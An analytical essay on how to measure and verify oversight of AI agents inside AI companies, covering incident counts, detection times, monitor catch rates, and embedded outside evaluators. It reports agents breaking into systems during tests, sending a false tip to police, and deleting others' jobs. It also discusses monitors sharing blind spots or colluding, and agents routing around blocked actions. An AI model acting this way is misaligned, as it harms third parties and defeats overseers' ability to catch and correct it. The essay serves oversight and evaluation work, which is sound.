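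Cutting off agents' internet access limits what they can do without improving how well the company oversees them. An agent without a connection can't send a false tip to the police, however badly the company monitors it. If Anthropic reports fewer website incidents next year, the suspension will be the obvious explanation, and the drop will be weak evidence that its monitors have improved. The number of incidents in the months after it restores access will be better evidence.

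### Do the incidents count against the September figures?

These cases do little to show that the 100% coverage figure itself is wrong, because it describes Anthropic's research platform in August. The break-ins and the UK test took place outside that platform, and the false tip probably did too. The cases with known dates also all happened before August.

But if the worst known misconduct happened in places the figures don't cover, readers can learn little from them about how likely such misconduct is. Anthropic acknowledges a gap in the security drive it began in April, which had strengthened the containment and monitoring of its internal agents: "What this work missed was evaluations". There was also a gap in the monitoring of ordinary internal work, where no monitor covered an agent whose sub-agent deleted other people's jobs on a sensitive cluster.

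At most, some of the cases came to light because Anthropic had widened its monitoring. Only the October cases surfaced after Anthropic had extended its offline monitoring, which may have helped reveal them. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the July search, and the January case came to light because Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR. AISI's own security team caught the UK activity.

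Anthropic deserves credit for searching, since nobody outside had connected the break-ins with Claude and it could probably have kept quiet. The record for 2026 is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to search old transcripts, but it gives little evidence, at least until August, that the company had a monitor that would raise the alarm unprompted.

### Why counting incidents doesn't work

It would be simpler to count incidents and see whether the number falls. The trouble is that the count depends on how hard the company looks and how much it tells:

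reported incidents = incidents that happened × share found × share disclosed

A company's count of reported incidents can rise even as its agents become safer and its monitoring improves. Suppose its agents cause ten incidents one year and it finds two, then they cause six the next year and it finds three. If it discloses everything it finds, the reported count rises by half. Anthropic's count of break-ins might still be zero if it had not searched its transcripts in July.

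A regulator who penalised companies for the number of incidents they report would discourage them from looking for incidents. Incident counts also leave out the actions that monitors block, so nobody can work out a catch rate from incidents alone.

There is also no agreed unit for counting incidents. AISI's case can be counted as one security incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. Anthropic reports it as nine runs out of 43 because it counts only runs with its own model. Anthropic's own security evaluations produced four incidents in seven runs, because four of the runs attacked the same company.

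Another problem is that incidents can be reported months after they happen. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is dated 1 September but describes break-ins between April and July. It leaves out the January case, which Anthropic disclosed eight days after the entry's date. A chart based on report dates would show a cluster of incidents in late summer, when companies were searching hardest for them.

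Plotting incidents by the date they happened is misleading in the opposite way, because recent months look safe when their incidents haven't been found yet. If discovery takes as long as it did in the January case, the count for August 2026 could keep rising until the following spring.

Even a perfect count of incidents would depend on which models the company was running and what it asked them to do. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If a company replaced the older model with a newer one, incidents could fall by more than half with no change in oversight.

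### What a time to detection would add

How long an incident went unnoticed is a better measure of oversight than the number of incidents, because it depends less on how often agents misbehave. It is also easy to compare with how fast harm happens. The malicious code in the registry reached 15 systems in about an hour. Blocked actions on the research platform reportedly get human review within a week, which in a case like that would help only with learning what went wrong. A monitor would have to respond within minutes to prevent the damage.

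A company should report three intervals, each starting when the agent acts: the time until someone notices, the time until the activity stops, and the time until the people affected are told. These can differ a great deal. AISI took up to three days to notice, and then less than an hour to stop everything. In the Philadelphia case, there was nothing left to stop by the time anyone noticed, but the police didn't hear about the tip until October and could reasonably have wanted to know sooner.

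Like a count, the average delay can mislead because it includes only the incidents that somebody found. A company that discovers five incidents within a day each and misses six others has a median detection time of under a day. If it then searches its old transcripts and finds the other six, each about 200 days old, the median jumps to about 200 days, and its record looks much worse because it did the search. Companies should therefore separate the incidents that routine monitoring caught from those that later searches found.

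Planted test cases avoid this problem, because the company knows when each one began and how many there were. It could run 100 of them over several months and report that its monitors and reviewers noticed 60 within an hour, 75 within a day and 85 within a week. The total would include the 15 that nobody noticed, which a count of real incidents would leave out.

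## Outside verification and comparison between companies

A company that plants its own test cases also decides how hard they are, so someone outside the company needs to check even a good detection rate. The September figures also need an outside check, because Anthropic did the counting itself and used Claude to grade the automation of research and do at least some of the monitoring.

If a company uses one Claude model to check another, the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions and a monitor catches 900. The company doesn't know about the other 100, so it has a second model reread everything. If the second model catches 90% of harmful actions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, it finds 90 of the 100. The company then knows of 990 harmful actions and puts the monitor's catch rate at 900/990, or 91%, which is close to the true rate of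 90%. But if both models are unable to detect the same 80 of the 100, the second model finds only 18 of the remaining 20. The company then puts the catch rate at 900/918, or 98%, and believes the monitor misses one harmful action in 50 when it really misses one in ten.

Anthropic's August Risk Report included Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. This review may well find mistakes in an argument, but it can't replace an outside review. An outside review could use a model from another company, which should share fewer of Claude's blind spots, or people could label a sample of transcripts by hand. Both options require someone outside Anthropic to see the transcripts.

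### METR's three reviews

Anthropic discovered the January break-in while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit. METR published three reviews of the company in autumn 2026, but none was an audit of the oversight figures.

| Review | What METR could see | Main finding | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited | None |
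| Automated research, 5 November | The private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold | METR describes those that mattered |
| Research acceleration, 5 November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Progress was about twice as fast as before | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The misalignment review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is the most relevant to oversight. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. But they called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples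 that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers' unfavourable opinion doesn't contradict the 100% coverage figure, because a monitor can read everything on a platform and still be bad at recognising misconduct, which the September figures don't measure. But the review was fairly lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's document. They also judged the monitoring as it stood before Anthropic extended it in August, so their review can't establish how good the monitoring was in the month the figures cover.

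A verdict of low risk that rests on models' limited capabilities will also soon be out of date. Once models can do serious damage, the risk stays low only if the alignment training and safeguards work.

METR's acceleration estimate gives some idea of how soon that could happen. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted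 for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The speed of AI progress affects how long a test of Anthropic's monitors stays useful, though it doesn't show whether the monitors catch anything. If progress has doubled in speed, a monitor that passed a test in January will by July be overseeing agents that would previously have taken a year to develop. A company that used to retest its monitors every six months would need to retest them every three months.

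METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is further from the subject, but it shows what an outsider can learn from private documents. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

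The public sentence was defensible, but it conveyed more certainty than Anthropic had. Oversight figures could mislead in the same way. A company could fairly say that reviews happen "within a week" if nearly all of them take a day, or if most take six days and it isn't sure about the rest. An evaluator who has seen the underlying data can warn readers about the difference without publishing the data.

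Reviews can also change what a company publishes. In an earlier review from May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February argument about automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report.

### What Anthropic keeps confidential

Anthropic had the right to veto the October misalignment review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

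For the acceleration assessment, however, Anthropic redacted a majority of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in interpreting that evidence, as well as its honesty.

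METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any findings depended heavily on the hidden information. This is part of an approach to transparency that METR published on 14 October. METR also printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than redacting without saying so, because readers know where the argument has gaps.

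Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable reason to hide details of how it trains models, but it hardly applies to the share of agents that Anthropic monitors or the number of transcripts that people read, since neither would help a rival train a better model.

There is a stronger case for keeping some oversight results private. A list of the kinds of misconduct a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade the monitor, including a future model that came across the list. An overall catch rate, with the number of test cases and the date, reveals far less. Anthropic could publish the overall rate and let evaluators see the breakdown.

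### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic mainly addresses the problem of trust through *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and data. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in September, comparing them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models.

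Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need to be skilled at assessing frontier models and independent of the company, which includes holding none of its shares.

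Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of the six-person METR team. However, Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The misalignment review appeared five days after the announcement, but Anthropic had engaged METR for it beforehand under older terms, so it is a poor guide to what the embedded team will be able to find.

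Six people can't watch 30,000 agents. If each of them read 20 transcripts every working day, the team would get through 600 a week, or 0.6% of those that the offline monitor flags. They would do better to test the system that produces the figures:

| Published figure | What an evaluator could do |
|---|---|
| 100% coverage | Compare the model servers' records with the monitors' logs |
| One block in 47,000 decisions | Recount both totals, then send test actions through the monitor |
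| About 50 high-priority cases read a week | Reread a sample, including cases that the ranking left out |
| Review within a week | Take a random set of blocks and look up when a person opened each one |

Most of this verification requires raw logs and permission to run tests on live systems. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for *scheming* (covertly working against their developers), makes the general case for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models. It gives the example of whether monitors cover all deployments, which nobody can establish by testing a finished model from outside.

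*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), takes a similar view. It recommends that assessments begin with how companies monitor their internal agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and how well the models are aligned. It also calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear rules for escalating a serious concern. Continuous assessment would suit the oversight figures, because Anthropic changed its monitoring substantially within one month.

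Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

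The October review is some evidence against the harshest version of this argument. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to say publicly that the company's monitoring looked weaker than its published evidence suggested, especially while the company held a veto. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also took no payment for the acceleration assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The point about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator that can stay only as long as the company allows has a reason to avoid conflict, even if its staff are honest.

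In November Amodei called for legislation that would require evaluators inside frontier companies, risk assessments and outside testing. The same proposals would let the government block risky training, and might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators with a legal right to be inside a company could publish a low catch rate without worrying about losing access. The law would still have to say who chooses and pays them, because a company could otherwise pick a lenient evaluator.

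### Apollo's claims about monitoring

Evaluators with employee-like access still need to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Unlike an open-ended inspection, this approach lets readers know which problems an evaluator was looking for when the evaluator reports finding none.

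monika_j and Hobbhahn apply the method to monitoring. Besides the claims that monitors run everywhere and would detect a rogue agent, they include a claim that the monitors themselves are *trusted*. A monitor built from the same model as the agent could be perfectly capable of recognising misconduct and still fail to report it, if it had picked up the same unwanted goals.

Here is what could disprove each of these claims, and what the September figures contribute:

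| Claim | Evidence against it | Relevant September figure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors run in all internal settings | One agent at work with no monitor | 100% coverage, but on one platform |
| Monitors would detect a rogue agent | Realistic test attacks that go unflagged | None |
| The monitors are trusted | Misconduct that the monitor passes and an unrelated model flags, with no innocent explanation | None |

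A single counterexample is enough to disprove the claim about coverage. The claim about detection is harder to establish, because passing a test can't rule out failure. A monitor that misses 3% of attacks would still catch all 100 in a test about one time in twenty:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a monitor catches all 100 attacks in a test, an evaluator can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 3% of similar attacks. With 30,000 agents running, even a 1% miss rate could mean many missed attacks.

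monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out sandboxes and blocking. They are interested in whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately. Their claims suit Anthropic's offline monitoring, but an evaluator could confirm all of them without learning whether the online monitor stops harmful actions in time. To check the block rate, Anthropic would need to add a claim of its own, for example that the online monitor stops at least 90% of a stated set of harmful actions before they run.

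The first trial of the method is at OpenAI. Apollo Research announced in November, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that six of its staff would work inside the company for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether models try to subvert their developers during internal use and whether reasoning related to subversion would be detectable.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This restriction could matter especially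 for assessing human review. The logs show that someone closed a case, but an evaluator might learn only from talking to a reviewer that nobody has time to read the long ones.

OpenAI also made agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a further METR assessment of its monitors, and METR published a proposal for it on 14 October. Mowshowitz welcomes all four evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised in September, because OpenAI grants it according to what each assessment needs. This is a drawback for checking a coverage figure, because an evaluator who sees only the systems that the company considers relevant may miss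 one that it forgot to monitor.

### Why OpenAI's figure can't be ranked against Anthropic's

OpenAI published its own figure in September 2026. More than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours reportedly needed at least one human intervention. Comparing this with Anthropic's figure of one blocked action in 47,000 does not show that OpenAI supervises its agents more closely or that its agents go wrong more often.

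OpenAI's figure is a share of tasks, while Anthropic's is a share of decisions. To compare them roughly, we can assume that an agent makes one decision every 80 seconds, which would be the average for Anthropic's agents if 30,000 of them had run all month. A six-hour task would then involve 270 decisions. At Anthropic's block rate, about one in 170 such tasks (0.6%) would include a block, which is still nearly a hundred times lower than OpenAI's figure.

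The remaining difference is that Anthropic's figure counts actions that an automated monitor stopped, while OpenAI's counts tasks in which a person stepped in. People step in for many reasons unrelated to danger. For example, the engineer telling the pipeline agent which of two file formats to use is a human intervention, but no action has been blocked. If the monitor refuses the command with the colleague's password and the agent finds another route without human help, only a block has occurred.

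A company could truthfully report two very different oversight rates for the same month. Suppose its agents complete 1,000 six-hour tasks, with 270 decisions in each. Engineers step in at least once in 550 of the tasks, mostly to answer questions, and the monitor blocks six of the 270,000 decisions. The company could say that people intervened in 55% of tasks and that the monitor blocked one decision in 45,000.

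OpenAI's figure also leaves out failed tasks, which could bias it in either direction. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 tasks and succeed at 600, and people intervene in 330 of the successes, or 55%. If the other 400 failed because nobody was paying attention, people might have intervened in only 100 of them, making the overall rate 43%. If people tried hard to rescue the failing tasks and intervened in 360 of them, the overall rate would be 69%. The failed tasks may be more interesting for judging oversight, because some probably failed when a person stopped an agent that was doing something it shouldn't.

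It is also unclear whether a rise or a fall in the intervention rate would be an improvement. The rate falls when agents become more capable and need less help, but it also falls when people stop checking. If the rate fell while defects in the finished work held steady, that would suggest the agents had become more capable.

### Giving two companies the same test

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to a fair comparison than the companies' own figures do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents inside the companies. Because METR assessed all four over the same four weeks, differences between them are less likely to come from differences in method. The assessment period ended months before the September figures, so the pilot can't confirm them.

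Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. To compare monitors, an outside evaluator could run a private set of test transcripts through each company's monitors and publish the results side by side. The set has to stay private because a company that knew the cases could tune its monitor to catch them. METR staff have already found previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, as METR reported in March and October, so such a test would probably find weaknesses too.

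A ranking would need to account for false alarms as well as catch rates. Suppose one company's monitor catches 90% of the test attacks and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless transcripts, while another's catches 95% and wrongly flags one in 100. On 50 million transcripts a week, someone would have to read about 5,000 false alarms from the first monitor and 500,000 from the second. The evaluator should therefore set both monitors to the same false alarm rate before comparing what they catch.

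A shared test would also need adjusting for each company's tools. An attack that uses Anthropic's job scheduler makes no sense at a company with a different one, and a monitor might flag it just because the commands are unfamiliar. The evaluator would have to translate each case into commands that the company's agents use, then ask the company's staff whether the result looks natural.

### What a shared standard has to define

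Even with outside evaluators, companies will keep publishing figures from their own logs, because evaluators can't cover every day as logs do. For those figures to be comparable, companies would have to agree on at least five definitions.

*Platform* should mean every system on which the company's models act as agents, including test environments and training runs. A company that reports 100% coverage of a platform handling a fifth of its agents' activity has shown only that it monitors 20% of that activity. A company that reports 90% coverage of all its agents' activity has shown more, even though its reported figure is lower. A company could report separate figures for each system if it also gave each system's share of the total activity.

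The block rate depends on what counts as an *action*. The pipeline agent could run its 40 commands one at a time, or write them into a script and run that once. If the monitor blocks the whole script because of the password, the block rate goes from one in 40 to one in one, though the agent attempted the same thing. The most practical rule is probably to count each request an agent makes to a tool, since companies can log these requests automatically. They should separately report requests that only read files, and say how often agents run scripts they have written themselves.

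The definition of a *block* depends mainly on who or what stopped the action. When the pipeline agent tries to open a folder it has no permission to read, the operating system may refuse before any monitor acts. A company with strict file permissions could then have a lower block rate than one with looser permissions, even if their agents behaved identically. A standard should count refusals by the monitor as blocks and list refusals by other controls separately. It should also distinguish actions the monitor stopped before they ran from those it interrupted partway, and record whether a person later overruled the monitor.

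A *review* should mean that a person opened the transcript, looked at both what the agent did and how it explained itself, and recorded a decision. Approving a code change or reading another model's summary would not qualify. Companies should count reviews of blocked actions separately from reviews of flagged transcripts, and report the total number waiting for review alongside the number completed.

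Companies need to agree in advance on a single *reporting period*. If the average wait for a review was three days in one month, five in the next and twelve in the third, a company free to choose its month would report three days. Quarterly figures would make this harder and would fit the schedule that GovAI recommends for evaluators' reports. A count of agents running at one moment should come with the average for the period, so that readers can tell whether that moment was typical. If a company later discovers agents it left out, it should correct the figures for the quarter in which they ran.
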